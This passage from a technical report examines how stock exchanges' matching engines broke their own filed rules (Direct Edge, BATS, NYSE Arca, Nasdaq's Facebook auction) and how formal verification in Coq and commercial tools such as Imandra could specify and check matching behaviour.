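The differences affect who trades first. Suppose a Price Adjust order reaches EDGA at 10:00:01 and a Hide Not Slide order with the same limit arrives at 10:00:05. At 10:00:09 the offer elsewhere rises. The Price Adjust order moves to $8.00 with a new timestamp of 10:00:09. The Hide Not Slide order keeps its 10:00:05 timestamp, so it goes ahead in the queue even though it arrived four seconds later.

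A high-frequency trading firm asked for a new order type in late 2008, when Direct Edge ran its two venues as alternative trading systems. The firm complained that price sliding made it lose its place in the queue. It told Direct Edge that with the new order type it would probably send 12 to 15 million orders a day, up from 4 to 5 million. Direct Edge introduced the order type, called Hide Not Slide, in May 2009 and emailed a description to all subscribers.

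The description was soon out of date. Direct Edge redesigned the EDGX version around the midpoint price. After two high-frequency trading firms objected to its first plan, it gave Hide Not Slide orders priority over other hidden orders at the midpoint. Direct Edge explained the final design to those two firms and some others that asked, but it sent no new general notice, and the public technical specification still gave the wrong ranking price for EDGX.

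Direct Edge also kept changing the default procedure for traders who had not chosen one. Hide Not Slide was the default on both exchanges in July 2010. In October Direct Edge switched both to Price Adjust, and in November it switched EDGA back. Before the October change, it reminded the high-frequency firms to mark their orders explicitly, because it feared losing revenue if they forgot.

The SEC found that the rules were inaccurate from July 2010 until late 2014. Direct Edge knew of the inaccuracies by July 2011, when it began sending draft corrections to SEC staff, but it did not formally file them until July and August 2014. SSEK Partners Group, a law firm that represents investors, traces the investigation to a complaint by Haim Bodek, a former high-frequency trader. The two exchanges paid $14 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2015) described the penalty as its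 largest against a national securities exchange and the case as its first to focus mainly on exchange order types.

Under the filed rules, every order that would lock or cross another exchange's quotation goes through the sliding procedure unless the trader opts out. The exchange's system violated this property. A proof about a model of the filed rules would not have revealed the violation, because the model would have had only one procedure and would have satisfied the property trivially.

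A conformance test could have found the problem with two orders. After October 2010, a tester could have sent EDGX the $8.01 buy order from the example without choosing a procedure, then an order to sell at $8.00. The two orders would trade under the filed rule but not under Price Adjust, which limits the buy order to $7.99. An audit that replayed EDGX's order log through the filed rule would have found the same discrepancy many times.

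Direct Edge's public specification described Price Adjust and Single Re-Price, both of which contradicted its filed rules. Anyone who modelled the two documents and tried to prove them equivalent would have found a counterexample without needing access to the system. The comparison would not have revealed how Hide Not Slide actually behaved on EDGX, because both documents described it incorrectly.

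### A fault that a model of the real design could have found

EDGX also had a design fault in its first weeks, which came from combining Hide Not Slide with a post-only instruction. A post-only order must not trade immediately with an order already in the book, usually because its owner wants the rebate that exchanges pay for orders that wait. The SEC gives the following sequence.

1. A displayed order to sell at $8.00 is waiting on EDGX.
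2. A post-only Hide Not Slide order to buy at $8.00 arrives. It may not trade with the waiting seller, so EDGX puts it in the book.
3. A second order to sell at $8.00 arrives and trades with the buyer at once.

The second seller has traded ahead of the first at the same price. Each instruction works as designed, and the fault appears only when all three orders arrive in this sequence. Members complained that newer orders seemed to jump over theirs. On September 2, 2010, EDGX changed the logic so that the buy order could not trade at $8.00 while a displayed seller on EDGX was waiting at that price.

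Formal verification is most useful for problems like this one, where the property is ordinary price-time priority between two sellers and the counterexample needs only three orders. But the model would have had to include Hide Not Slide, which EDGX's filed rules omitted. A verifier working from the rulebook would have missed the fault, just as a member reading it would have.

The settlement required each exchange's chief executive to certify every year for three years that the rules described all order types. If the SEC found the rules incomplete, it could order a consultant to check each order type "in the full range of potential order book and execution scenarios." That range is too large for a person to check case by case, but software that divides a model's behaviour into regions could do at least part of the checking.

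### BATS: trades at forbidden prices for four years

BATS Global Markets, which merged with Direct Edge in January 2014, had its own price-sliding problem. On January 9, 2013, it announced that its two stock exchanges and its options exchange had sometimes executed trades at impermissible prices since October 2008.

The relevant federal rules were Rule 611, the rule against trade-throughs, and Regulation SHO, which restricts short sales (sales of borrowed shares). Once a stock has fallen 10% from the previous day's close, short sales generally must be priced above the national best bid until the end of the next trading day.

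The TRADE's *BATS looks to compensate after long-term system error* reported 445,203 affected trades between October 24, 2008, and January 4, 2013, or 0.04% of trading in that period. Flanagan (2013), in *Bats Trading Glitch Ramps Up Investor ‘Paranoia’*, reported 436,528. Both gave a figure of about $420,361, which The TRADE called the value of the trades and Flanagan called the traders' losses. It must be the losses, because otherwise the average trade would have been worth less than a dollar.

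The loss was about 95 cents per trade, which helps explain why the problem lasted more than four years. BATS told Flanagan that it had found the fault in an internal review and that no member had ever reported it. The company said it would discuss retroactive compensation with the SEC. The reports from that month mention no penalty.

In a notice quoted in WatersTechnology's *BATS Admits Price Execution Error*, BATS blamed "the sequencing of certain required events in the Matching Engine" after a change in the NBBO. An invented example shows how sequence can matter. The short-sale restriction is on, the national best bid is $10.00, and the book holds a hidden short sale at $10.01 and a buy order pegged to the best bid. The best bid then rises to $10.02, so the engine must move the short sale to $10.03 and the buy order to $10.02. Nothing trades if it moves the short sale first, but if it moves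 the buy order first and looks for matches before moving the short sale, it matches the buy order at $10.02 with the short sale at $10.01 and executes a short sale below the best bid.

The trade-through problem seems to have had a different cause. The TRADE reported that BATS needed a rule change to fix it, and BATS filed one on January 25, the date by which it had hoped to have the fault fixed. The filing, published in the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2013), does not refer to the January 9 notice, but it describes the same rare situation, in which another exchange locks or crosses an order already displayed by BATS.

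In the filing's example, the best offer elsewhere is $10.12 and BATS receives an order to buy at $10.12. It displays the order at $10.11 but ranks it at $10.12. Another exchange then lowers its offer to $10.11. Under the old rule, BATS normally re-ranked such an order only to a more aggressive price, so the order stayed ranked at $10.12. An incoming sell order could then trade with it at $10.12 while another exchange displayed a better offer of $10.11. The amendment lowers the order's ranking to $10.11 in this situation, and the order keeps its place in the queue at that price.

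If this was the cause of the trade-throughs, BATS's code was following BATS's rule. A conformance test generated from the rule would have required the order to stay at $10.12, so the system would have passed. For the rule to be safe, no order can trade at a price worse than another exchange's protected quotation, except where Rule 611 permits it. This property holds when the order enters the book and after further orders on BATS, but it fails when the price changes on another exchange. An inductive proof has to cover that change, so trying to prove the rule safe would have exposed the flaw, whereas someone writing tests by hand may only think of events on BATS itself.

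The exception in the property is necessary because the amended BATS rule still permits a lawful trade-through. If the other exchange's offer drops to $10.10, it crosses the displayed bid of $10.11. BATS still lets the order trade at $10.11, which Rule 611 allows because the market is crossed.

The short-sale fault is harder to find with a model. Many modellers would treat a change in the NBBO as a single step in which all orders are repriced at once. That simplification is sensible, but it omits the moment when the wrong trade happens. An audit that compared each trade's price with the best quotations at that instant, and set aside the lawful exceptions, would have caught both faults. BATS must have done something similar to count the affected trades, and it could have done so in 2008.

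### NYSE Arca: the code changed before the rule did

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and its sister exchanges settled two cases over missing or broken rules. The first, the SEC's *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2014), covers NYSE, NYSE Arca, NYSE MKT and the broker that routed their orders, and imposed a $4.5 million penalty. It describes separate incidents, and the two that concern Arca's matching engine are the most useful here.

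Arca offered a hidden order, the Mid-Point Passive Liquidity Order, that trades at the midpoint of the best bid and offer. Under Arca's rule, if the market was locked, meaning the bid equaled the offer, the order would trade at that price. In the autumn of 2009, Arca decided that these orders should instead wait until the market was no longer locked. The new software went live on March 29, 2010, but the corresponding rule change did not take effect until May 21.

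For 53 days, Arca failed to make trades that its rule required. For example, if the bid and offer were both $20.00 and a hidden midpoint buyer was waiting, a seller at $20.00 should have traded with that buyer but did not. An Arca employee noticed the discrepancy on April 7 and told the legal staff, but Arca left the new code running. It filed the rule change two days later. The SEC's staff rejected the filing because Arca had not given enough advance notice, and Arca filed again on April 21.

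The broken property here is that in a locked market, an eligible midpoint order trades at the locked price with any seller or buyer who accepts it. Both the old and new designs were coherent, and a proof about either would have succeeded. The exchange's mistake was to run the new design while the old rule was still in force. Conformance tests based on the rule then in effect would have caught the mistake on the first day. If the programmers had updated the tests together with the code, as programmers usually do, the tests would have passed. A firm that verifies its rules would therefore need to record when each version of the model takes effect, and keep any release that matches only a future version out of production.

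Arca's other fault, which the SEC also found at UBS, was accepting sub-penny orders. On November 28, 2008, Arca changed its system so that stocks below $1.00 could trade in fractions of a cent and midpoint orders could trade at half-cent prices in any stock. Both are legal. The change also let traders put a sub-penny limit on a midpoint order in a stock above $1.00, which Rule 612 forbids. Arca accepted such orders from January 2, 2009, to October 18, 2010, and learned of the problem only when a customer contacted it on October 7, 2010.

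In October 2009, SEC inspectors recommended that Arca periodically monitor whether its system rejected such orders. By November the system had been accepting illegal orders for most of a year, but Arca replied that month that the system was designed to enforce the rule and that its quality assurance was effective.

The property is that Arca accepts no order with a sub-penny limit price of $1.00 or more. As at UBS, one test message or a search of the order log would have revealed the fault. A proof about the new design might also have found it. Arca's reply to the inspectors was in effect a claim about the design, and nobody had checked that claim against the running system.

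### Other failures at the NYSE exchanges

The 2014 order also covers the New York Block Exchange, a facility for large trades that opened on January 29, 2009. Under its rule, the facility had access to hidden orders in NYSE's book, but the data feed that would have shown them was not ready until April 3. As a result, some orders that should have traded against hidden orders did not. The programmers in Chicago had known since July 2008 that the feed might be late, but nobody told the lawyers in New York who were writing the rule. NYSE's partner in the venture discovered the fault within a week of the opening.

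The matching logic may have been correct, but a proof of it would have assumed that the missing feed was present. An end-to-end test that placed a hidden order in NYSE's book and then sent a block order that should find it would have exposed the missing feed.

The second incident was a leak of order imbalances, the excess of buying or selling interest at the close. NYSE's rule allowed it to send floor brokers an automatic feed of these imbalances from 3:40 p.m., but after a systems change in December 2008 the feed started at 2:00 p.m. Senior staff noticed soon afterwards, and the SEC's staff objected in October 2009 and again in March 2010, but NYSE did not stop the early feed until May 17, 2010. The property that no floor broker receives the feed before 3:40 p.m. is unrelated to matching, so a verified matching engine could not have enforced it, but a simple check of the time on each day's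 first message would have.

The order also describes an accident that shows the risk of testing a live exchange. On January 11, 2010, an Arca employee mistakenly connected an automated testing tool to the live market. In about fifteen minutes, the tool generated more than 18,000 orders and trades of over 28 million shares. The exchanges' routing broker ended up with positions worth more than $4 billion and lost $1,175,274 closing them.

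The second settlement, in March 2018, combined five investigations and cost NYSE, NYSE Arca and NYSE American $14 million. According to the SEC, NYSE Arca had applied price collars on August 24, 2015, a day of extreme price swings, without a rule allowing them. The collars restricted the auctions that restart trading in a stock after a halt, so the auctions took longer to resolve imbalances. The rulebook was incomplete, and only a comparison with the auction's full behaviour could reveal the omission, since there was no rule on these collars to test against.

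SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions NYSE, American and Arca Exchanges* summarises another Arca incident covered by the same SEC order. While processing one order, a program entered a loop and sent 212 million extraneous messages. Arca eventually stopped trading in 134 securities, but its staff inadvertently used a procedure that halted trading in them on every US exchange, although the national rules gave no grounds for doing so.

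### Nasdaq: an auction that could not finish

A loop had caused far more trouble at Nasdaq on May 18, 2012, when Facebook's shares began trading. Nasdaq opens a newly listed stock with an auction. Traders enter and cancel orders beforehand, and at the scheduled time the system calculates a single price, executes the matching orders at that price and releases the stock for normal trading.

The calculation takes a short time, during which traders may cancel orders. Nasdaq's designers did not want to execute an order that its owner had just cancelled, so after each calculation the system checked whether any cancellations had arrived and, if so, calculated again. This worked well for ordinary listings, but so many people were sending and cancelling orders for Facebook that new cancellations arrived during each calculation, and the system kept starting over.

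A simple model shows why earlier experience was a poor guide. Suppose a calculation takes *T* seconds and cancellations arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per second. The probability that none arrives during a calculation is e^(−*rT*), so the expected number of attempts is e^(*rT*). In an invented example where *T* is a hundredth of a second and 10 cancellations arrive per second, the system needs 1.1 attempts on average, and hardly anyone would notice the loop. With 1,000 cancellations per second, it needs about 22,000 attempts, which take 220 seconds, about 20,000 times as long.

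Unlike the other faults in this section, this one was visible within minutes. Nasdaq's managers got the auction to finish by switching to a version of the system without the check, and trading began at about 11:30, roughly half an hour late. But they had not understood the whole problem, and the auction left out orders that had arrived while the system was looping. More than 30,000 orders remained stuck for over two hours, although Nasdaq should have executed or cancelled them promptly. A year later Nasdaq's parent agreed to pay $10 million to settle charges that it had violated securities laws during the offering, as Treasury & Risk's *SEC Making a Statement with NYSE Fine* (2014) notes.

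The first property to fail was that the auction, once started, eventually produces a price and opens the stock. This is a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. Most of the properties discussed so far are safety properties, which require that something bad, such as a trade at a forbidden price, never happens. The distinction matters because an engine that loops forever makes no trades, so it satisfies every property that forbids wrong trades.

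A finite sequence of events can show that a safety property is false, as the three orders on EDGX did. Disproving a liveness property requires an endless run, because after any finite sequence the expected event might still happen. Here, the counterexample is a run in which at least one cancellation arrives during every calculation.

A proof that a loop ends usually relies on a whole number that gets smaller on each repetition and cannot go below zero. Nasdaq's loop had no such number, because traders could always send another cancellation. In the random model above, the auction eventually finishes with probability 1, but a proof has to cover every input, however unlikely. The designers could have fixed this by, for example, allowing ten attempts and ignoring any cancellation that arrived after the tenth had begun. The number of attempts left would then fall from ten to zero. However, a trader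 who cancelled at the last moment might still buy shares, and the exchange would have to state that in its rules.

An exchange needs its auction to open the stock by a deadline, such as within five seconds, so a proof that the auction eventually finishes would not have been enough. Adding a deadline turns the requirement back into a safety property, since five seconds without a result are enough to show that it has failed. The deadline also makes the requirement testable, and a stress test with a realistic flood of cancellations would probably have revealed the loop before the day of the offering.

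A formal model would have revealed the problem only if it let traders act during the calculation. An auction is naturally modelled as a function that takes a fixed list of orders and returns a price. Coq accepts such a function only if it can establish that the function always finishes, and it would easily accept this one. The problem lay outside the function, in the way the calculation was repeated and in the messages that arrived while it ran.

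The second failure, the stuck orders, violated a property similar to Garg and Sarswat's conservation property. Every order that reaches the exchange must, within some fixed time, trade, wait in the book or go back to its owner. An automatic check comparing the number of orders received with the number accounted for would have shown the gap soon after the auction.

### What Regulation SCI requires

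The SEC adopted Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity, or Regulation SCI, in November 2014, after most of these events. It applies to exchanges, clearing agencies and the larger alternative trading systems, among others. The 2018 NYSE settlement included the SEC's first charge under the regulation, for failures in business continuity and disaster recovery.

To keep systems running, part of the regulation requires an exchange to have written policies and procedures for estimating the capacity it needs, running periodic stress tests, keeping its development and testing methods current, and regularly testing for vulnerabilities, including in backup systems. The exchange must also test its recovery plans with selected members at least once a year. The stress test requirement is the most relevant to Nasdaq's auction.

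Another part deals with systems that run smoothly but break the rules. It requires the exchange's policies to provide for tests of all covered systems before they go live, tests of every later change, and internal controls over changes. The policies must also include a plan for assessing whether the systems comply with the law and the exchange's own rules, with help from people who know those rules, and a plan for how regulatory staff and engineers will communicate about system design and testing. If the NYSE exchanges had followed such a communication plan in 2008, the programmers in Chicago would have had a formal occasion to tell the lawyers in New York about the missing feed.

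When responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that a system has broken the law or the exchange's rules, the exchange must begin to correct the problem. Unless the effect is minimal, it must also notify the SEC immediately, send a written report within 24 hours and inform the affected members. Arca's decision in April 2010 to leave its new code running would be much harder to defend under these provisions.

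The regulation lets the exchange choose its tests, as long as its policies are reasonably designed. It does not require a formal model, a proof, or a version of the rules that a computer can run. The tests therefore depend on how someone at the exchange reads the written rules, and if that person and the programmer misunderstand a rule in the same way, the system will pass despite the error.

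## Machine-checked matching algorithms tested on real exchange data

A regulator could independently check an exchange's trades by running the same orders through a second matching program and comparing the results. This works only if the second program is correct and the rules allow only one set of trades for those orders. Otherwise, a mismatch would not show that the exchange had broken the rules.

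Suneel Sarswat, a computer scientist at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research in Mumbai, and several co-authors have published work on both requirements since 2020. They define the matching rules in Coq, prove that a program follows them, and prove that any other program that follows them must produce essentially the same trades. They have also used Coq to convert the program into OCaml and run it on records from a real exchange.

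### Fair, uniform and maximum matchings

The researchers began with call auctions, which many exchanges use to open the trading day. In a call auction, the exchange collects orders for a fixed period and then matches them all at once, usually at a single price.

Sarswat and Singh (2020), in *Formally Verified Trades in Financial Markets*, formalised a simple version in which every order is for one share. An order for 500 shares has to become 500 separate orders, and the orders have no time stamps, so nothing decides between two buyers who bid the same price. Natarajan (2021), in *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets*, extended the theory to time-stamped orders of any size. Garg, Raja and colleagues (2024), in *Double Auctions*, streamlined it and made the programs faster. (Raja Natarajan also publishes as N. Raja.)

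In the 2024 version, an order consists of four whole numbers: an identifier, a time stamp, a quantity and a limit price in the smallest unit of currency. One order is more competitive than another on the same side if it comes first under price-time priority. The other definitions build on these two.

- A matching is a set of trades in which every price lies between the seller's limit and the buyer's, and no order trades more than its quantity.
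- A matching is fair if, whenever an order trades at all, every more competitive order on the same side trades in full.
- It is uniform if all its trades have the same price.
- It is maximum if no other matching of the same orders has a larger volume.
- It is optimal-uniform if it is uniform and no other uniform matching has a larger volume.

An ideal auction would be fair, uniform and maximum, but some sets of orders make that impossible. Suppose two buyers each want one share, one for at most $100 and the other for at most $90. Two sellers each offer one share, one for at least $80 and the other for at least $95. Two shares can trade only if the $100 buyer trades with the $95 seller and the $90 buyer with the $80 seller. The first trade must be priced at $95 or more and the second at $90 or less, so at most one share can trade at any single price.

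| Single price | Shares wanted | Shares offered | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 to $90 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Between $90 and $95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $95 to $100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Exchanges that open at a single price accept the lower volume because traders may object if others pay a different price for the same share at the same moment. The goal in these auctions is a matching that is fair and optimal-uniform.

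Volume is limited even when trades can have separate prices. Garg and colleagues prove that for any price *p*, the volume of a matching is at most the demand at *p* plus the supply at *p*. This is because, for every traded share, either the buyer is willing to pay *p*, or the buyer's limit is below *p* and the seller must therefore accept less than *p*. Suppose a third buyer joins the example at $85 and a third seller at $98. At $92, demand and supply are still one share each, so no pricing scheme could trade more than two shares.

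### Two algorithms and their proofs

The verified algorithm for a single price sorts the buy and sell orders from most to least competitive. It matches the best buyer with the best seller for as many shares as both can trade, and repeats this with whatever is left until the best remaining buyer bids less than the best remaining seller asks. In the original example, it matches the $100 buyer with the $80 seller and stops. It then gives every trade the limit price of the last seller it matched. This respects everyone's limit, because every matched seller asked for that price or less and every matched buyer bid that price or more.

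The correctness theorem is that the algorithm's output is fair and optimal-uniform for any orders with distinct identifiers and time stamps. The harder part is proving that no other single-price matching has a larger volume. In another such matching, the best buyer may trade with some other seller, and the best seller with some other buyer. All four accept the same price, so they can swap partners without changing the volume, which pairs the best buyer with the best seller. After enough swaps, these two trade as many shares with each other as they do under the algorithm. The proof then sets those shares aside and repeats the argument for the remaining orders.

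To maximise volume when trades can have different prices, the second algorithm matches the best buyer with the most expensive seller that the buyer can afford. This leaves the cheaper sellers for buyers with lower limits and, in the example, produces the two trades at separate prices.

On its own, this method can be unfair. If the $100 buyer were the only buyer, the $95 seller would make the sale and the $80 seller would get nothing. A further procedure fixes this by going through the trades from the lowest price to the highest and assigning each one to the cheapest seller who still has shares. Here, the $80 seller takes over the sale at $95. The new seller can always accept the price, because for every price *p*, the sellers willing to accept *p* or less offered at least as many shares as originally traded at *p* or less. Garg and colleagues prove that this procedure makes any matching fair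 to sellers without changing its volume or the quantity each buyer gets. Since the algorithm already serves the most competitive buyers first, the final matching is both maximum and fair on both sides. A mirror-image procedure reassigns trades among buyers, and applying both procedures makes any matching fair.

These algorithms are simple, but proving them correct in Coq took some care. In the 2020 version, the obvious induction failed when two buyers had the same limit price, because after one step the list of remaining trades could still contain a bid that the procedure had already used. Sarswat and Singh avoided this by reasoning about the list of prices instead of the bids.

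### What is unique in a call auction

More than one matching can be fair and optimal-uniform for the same orders. Suppose everyone has the same limit price, one buyer wants one share and another wants two, and one seller offers one share and another offers two. The small buyer could trade with the small seller and the large buyer with the large seller. Or the large seller could sell one share to each buyer, and the small seller could sell one to the large buyer. All three shares trade either way, so both matchings satisfy the definitions. A program that compared lists of trades would therefore report a violation where there was none.

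Each order trades the same total quantity in the two matchings. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds for any two fair matchings of the same orders that have the same volume. Any two fair and optimal-uniform matchings of the same orders have the same volume by definition, so the theorem applies to them.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose both matchings are fair, but Ann buys more shares in matching 1 than in matching 2. The totals are equal, so some other buyer, Bob, must buy more in matching 2. If Ann's bid is more competitive than Bob's, matching 2 is unfair, because Bob buys shares there while Ann's order is incomplete. If Bob's bid is more competitive, matching 1 is unfair for the same reason. The argument for sellers is the same.

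A converse theorem shows that a matching is fair if it gives every order the same quantity as a fair matching does. A regulator can therefore check an auction without seeing the exchange's code, by running the verified program on the same orders, comparing the quantity for each order, and confirming from the trade records that all trades had one acceptable price. The auction was correct by these definitions if the quantities agree and the price check passes. If the quantities differ, either the exchange's result was not fair and optimal-uniform or the records are wrong.

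The definitions do not determine the price, though. In the first example, the $100 buyer and the $80 seller could trade anywhere from $80 to $100, and the verified algorithm chooses $80. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this freedom, which does not affect their theorems, but the choice can cost one of the traders $20. An exchange that always chose the price most favourable to sellers would pass the test. If the exchange's rulebook specified how to choose the price, the regulator would need to add that rule as another property.

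### One hundred auctions from a real exchange

Natarajan, like Garg and colleagues, describes a test on data from a prominent, unnamed stock exchange. The test covered the 100 largest stocks by market value on one day and compared the exchange's quantities for each order with the verified program's output. The quantities agreed for 97 stocks, and the checker printed "Violation detected!" for the other three.

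In each of these three stocks, the exchange had left a market sell order unmatched. The checker gives such an order a limit price of zero, which makes it more competitive than any ordinary sell order, so in a fair auction it should trade in full before any ordinary sell order trades. These three were the only market sell orders in the data, but the exchange did match market buy orders.

The raw data also contained a request to update each of the three orders, with the same price and timestamp as the auction. Timestamps are in microseconds, so a trader could hardly have matched both by chance. The researchers suspect that the exchange's own system generated the requests, perhaps under a rule they did not know about.

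An exchange might, for example, convert leftover market orders into limit orders at the auction price so they can stay in the book when continuous trading begins. That would explain the update requests, but not why the market sell orders were left over when other sellers had traded. Since every market sell order in the sample was treated the same way, an unstated rule or a consistent fault seems more likely than a bug that appears only under rare conditions.

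When the researchers removed market sell orders before the comparison, all 100 stocks passed. But removing them assumes that the exchange was entitled to ignore them, and a regulator would want to know whether it was. The next step would be to ask the exchange which rule applied. If the rule is in the rulebook, the formal definitions need to include it. If it is not, then the exchange, like Direct Edge, followed a rule that its rulebook left out.

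### Three properties that determine continuous trading

The economics literature defined call auctions fairly clearly, but in 2021 Natarajan still described the specifications for continuous trading as vague. The following year, Garg and Sarswat proposed a specification with three properties that must hold after the engine processes each instruction.

- **Positive bid-ask spread.** Every buy order left in the book has a lower limit price than every sell order left in the book.
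- **Price-time priority.** If an order trades, every more competitive order on the same side trades in full.
- **Conservation.** The trades form a valid matching, and what remains of each order is its previous quantity minus what it traded, with its identifier, price and time stamp unchanged.

The four-line book from the start of this reference shows how they work together. Order B offers 300 shares at $10.02, C, which arrived later, offers 100 at the same price, and A offers 200 at $10.03. Someone then sends an order to buy 350 shares at $10.02.

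Positive spread requires all 350 shares to trade, because otherwise the book would still contain both a buyer and a seller at $10.02. Price-time priority requires B to sell all 300 of its shares before C sells any, so C sells 50. Conservation requires the engine to leave C's other 50 shares in the book with their original price and timestamp, and to leave A unchanged. Together, these three properties determine everything about the result except the trade prices.

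Each property is necessary. Without positive spread, an engine that never made a trade would qualify. Without price-time priority, C could sell 100 shares and B only 250. Without conservation, the engine could make the right trades and then discard the rest of C's order.

The general theorem is that if two programs have all three properties and receive the same instructions, then after every instruction they leave the same orders in the book and have the same total quantity traded between each buy order and each sell order. One trade of 300 shares between a pair of orders is treated the same as two trades of 150.

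To prove this, Garg and Sarswat first consider a single instruction. If the programs start with the same book, the three properties guarantee that they finish with the same trades and the same book, as in the example. Both programs begin with an empty book, so they agree after the first instruction, then after the second, and so on.

This is stronger than the result for call auctions, where only each order's total is unique. In continuous trading, the orders already in the book cannot trade with one another, so every trade at a given step involves the new order. The quantity traded by each waiting order therefore determines the quantity traded between each pair.

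Garg and Sarswat also prove that a natural matching algorithm has all three properties, which shows that the properties are consistent. The priority rules in UBS's filing, as its modellers read them, were inconsistent.

### Two stocks and ten million random orders

To check a day's trading, the program processes the exchange's order log one instruction at a time and compares the trades it produces at each step with the exchange's. Garg and Sarswat report results for two stocks. All the trades matched for one, whose log had about 16,000 instructions, but the program found a mismatch for the other, whose log had about 15,000. The two checks took less than a second in total.

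The mismatch arose because the log listed an instruction to delete an order before the order itself. When the verified program reaches such an instruction, it finds nothing to delete, and it later adds the order to the book as usual. If the exchange had cancelled the order, its book and the program's would differ from then on. The exchange's engine may have processed the messages correctly and the log may have recorded them in the wrong sequence, but it is impossible to tell from the log alone. A sample of two stocks is also too small to show how common such anomalies are.

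The 2022 program was fast enough for these stocks but not for heavily traded ones. It stored waiting orders in sorted lists, so adding or deleting an order could mean going through the whole list, and the total time grew roughly with the square of the number of orders. Garg and Sarswat (2024), in *Efficient and Verified Continuous Double Auctions*, replaced the lists with balanced search trees, where the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the number of waiting orders. Their program keeps two trees for each side of the market, one sorted by price and time for matching and one sorted by identifier for deletions.

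They compared the programs on randomly generated orders.

| Orders | 2022 program | 2024 program |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1 min 1 s | 2 s |
| 1,000,000 | 53 min 47 s | 10 s |
| 2,000,000 | 4 h 20 min | 20 s |
| 10,000,000 | Not run | 1 min 47 s |

If the old program's running time grew exactly with the square of the number of orders, it would need about four and a half days to process ten million orders. A regulator could now check a busy stock within minutes of the close. Real orders may take more or less time than random ones, but even a tenfold slowdown would be tolerable for a check after trading hours.

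There is little room for a fundamentally faster method. Suppose someone submits *n* buy orders for one share each at different prices, followed by *n* sell orders with a limit of zero. The engine must match the buyers from the highest price to the lowest, which sorts the prices. Sorting *n* numbers by comparing them takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, and the new program is already this fast.

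Garg and Sarswat proved that the new program makes the same trades as the old one at every step, so the three properties proved for the old program also hold for the new one without a separate proof. A firm could use the same strategy when replacing slow, readable reference code with a faster version.

The new proof also exposed a gap in what Coq's standard library proved about its search trees. The library's theorems covered only the keys by which a tree sorts its entries. After inserting an order, one could prove that the tree contained an entry with that order's identifier, but not that the entry had the right price and quantity. An insertion procedure that corrupted the rest of the order would still have satisfied the theorems. Garg and Sarswat found no such corruption in the library's code, and they proved the stronger statements they needed.

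The proofs are much longer than the programs they verify.

| Work | Year | Market | Results proved | Lines of Coq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natarajan | 2021 | Call auctions | About 750 | About 12,000 |
| Garg and Sarswat | 2022 | Continuous trading | About 250 | About 6,000 |
| Garg and colleagues | 2024 | Call auctions | About 450 | About 9,000 |
| Garg and Sarswat | 2024 | Faster continuous trading | About 100 more, including definitions | About 1,500 more |

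The proofs for call auctions became shorter between 2021 and 2024, partly because the later version treats buy and sell orders as one kind of object, so their shared properties are proved only once. The UBS model was far shorter and covered more order types, but no completed proofs were reported for it.

### What the checker can miss

The verified program for continuous trading accepts only buy, sell and delete instructions, so someone has to translate a real exchange's log into these first. That translation happens outside Coq, and no theorem covers it.

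Some translations also rely on the exchange's own account of events. For the test exchange, Garg and Sarswat insert each stop order into the log at the trigger time that the exchange recorded. If the exchange activated a stop order too early, the checker would use the same wrong time and report no problem. It would also miss errors in the recorded arrival times. For the separate problem of unfair time stamps, they point to Libra, a system by Vasilios Mavroudis and Hayden Melton that uses randomness in routing orders to the engine to make access fairer.

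The uniqueness theorem also assumes that time stamps always increase and that an order reuses an earlier identifier only immediately after a deletion with that identifier. A translated log may not meet these conditions. When a trader reduces an order, the translation deletes it and enters a smaller one with the original time stamp, which violates the first condition. A deletion logged well before its order violates the second. The published theorem does not cover these cases, but the result probably still holds, because the argument for a single instruction requires only that the orders in the book have distinct identifiers and time stamps.

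The checker for continuous trading also ignores prices. A trade in the model consists of a buyer, a seller and a quantity, and Garg and Sarswat leave the price to be derived from the two orders. An exchange could match the right traders at the wrong price and still pass the check. A regulator would have to check prices separately. To detect faults like those at BATS, it would also need the quotes on other exchanges at the time of each trade.

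If someone had first translated UBS's pegged orders into limit orders at their current prices, such a checker would have reported a mismatch whenever the natural-only restriction made an order pass over a better-ranked one. The sub-penny orders would have been harder to detect. The model cannot represent them if prices are in cents, and with a smaller unit it treats them as ordinary orders and ranks them above whole-cent orders, as UBS did, because the three properties do not restrict which prices an order may have.

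Sarswat and Singh open with the example of NYSE Arca's unexecuted orders, apparently the midpoint orders in locked markets. The later checker has no translation for midpoint orders either.

The proofs also don't cover Coq's conversion to OCaml, the OCaml compiler, or the script that compares quantities in the call-auction test. Garg and Sarswat describe their extracted program as guaranteed to be bug-free, which is too strong. They proved that the algorithm has three properties, which the program also has if the conversion and compilation work correctly.

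Readers also have to check that the definitions express what was intended. In the 2024 paper on call auctions, the printed Coq definition of a maximum matching has an implication in the wrong place. Read literally, it requires every possible list of trades to be a valid matching, which is false, and it counts a list that is not a matching as maximum. This is probably a misprint, since the correctness theorem would be false under that definition and Coq would have rejected its proof. But Coq would have accepted the proof if a mistaken definition had made the theorem easier to prove.

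Garg and Sarswat list several markets that still needed a specification in 2022: exchanges with iceberg orders, decentralised cryptocurrency exchanges, and the New York Stock Exchange, whose parity rules can split a trade among several participants instead of giving it all to the earliest order. Each would need its own uniqueness theorem before a regulator could treat a mismatch as evidence of a violation.

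## Formal models of exchange rulebooks in commercial use

The Coq checkers are research programs that handle only a few kinds of order. Imandra sells models of trading venues to the firms that run them. Its founders modelled the UBS pool when the company was called Aesthetic Integration. The company has published its methods in detail, but most of the evidence about its customers comes from its own marketing.

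### From a rulebook to a daily check

The work begins with an executable model of the venue in the Imandra Modelling Language (IML), where a function cannot change anything outside itself. Because a matching engine constantly changes its order book, each function in the model must take the complete state of the venue (the clock, the book, the trading phase) as input and return a new state. Lin, Abdallah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Imandra CodeLogician* that loops become recursive functions because induction works naturally on functions of this kind.

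The next step is to state properties of the model and check them. Imandra can search every run up to a fixed number of steps for a counterexample, or attempt a proof by induction that covers runs of any length. Paul Brennan, Imandra's chief strategy officer, says in Best Execution's *Imandra's 'digital twin' exchange solution allows firms to test resilience* that the company typically states and checks properties for all the behaviours in an exchange's rulebook or trader manuals. For example, if the exchange ranks orders by price and time, the company proves that the model always does so.

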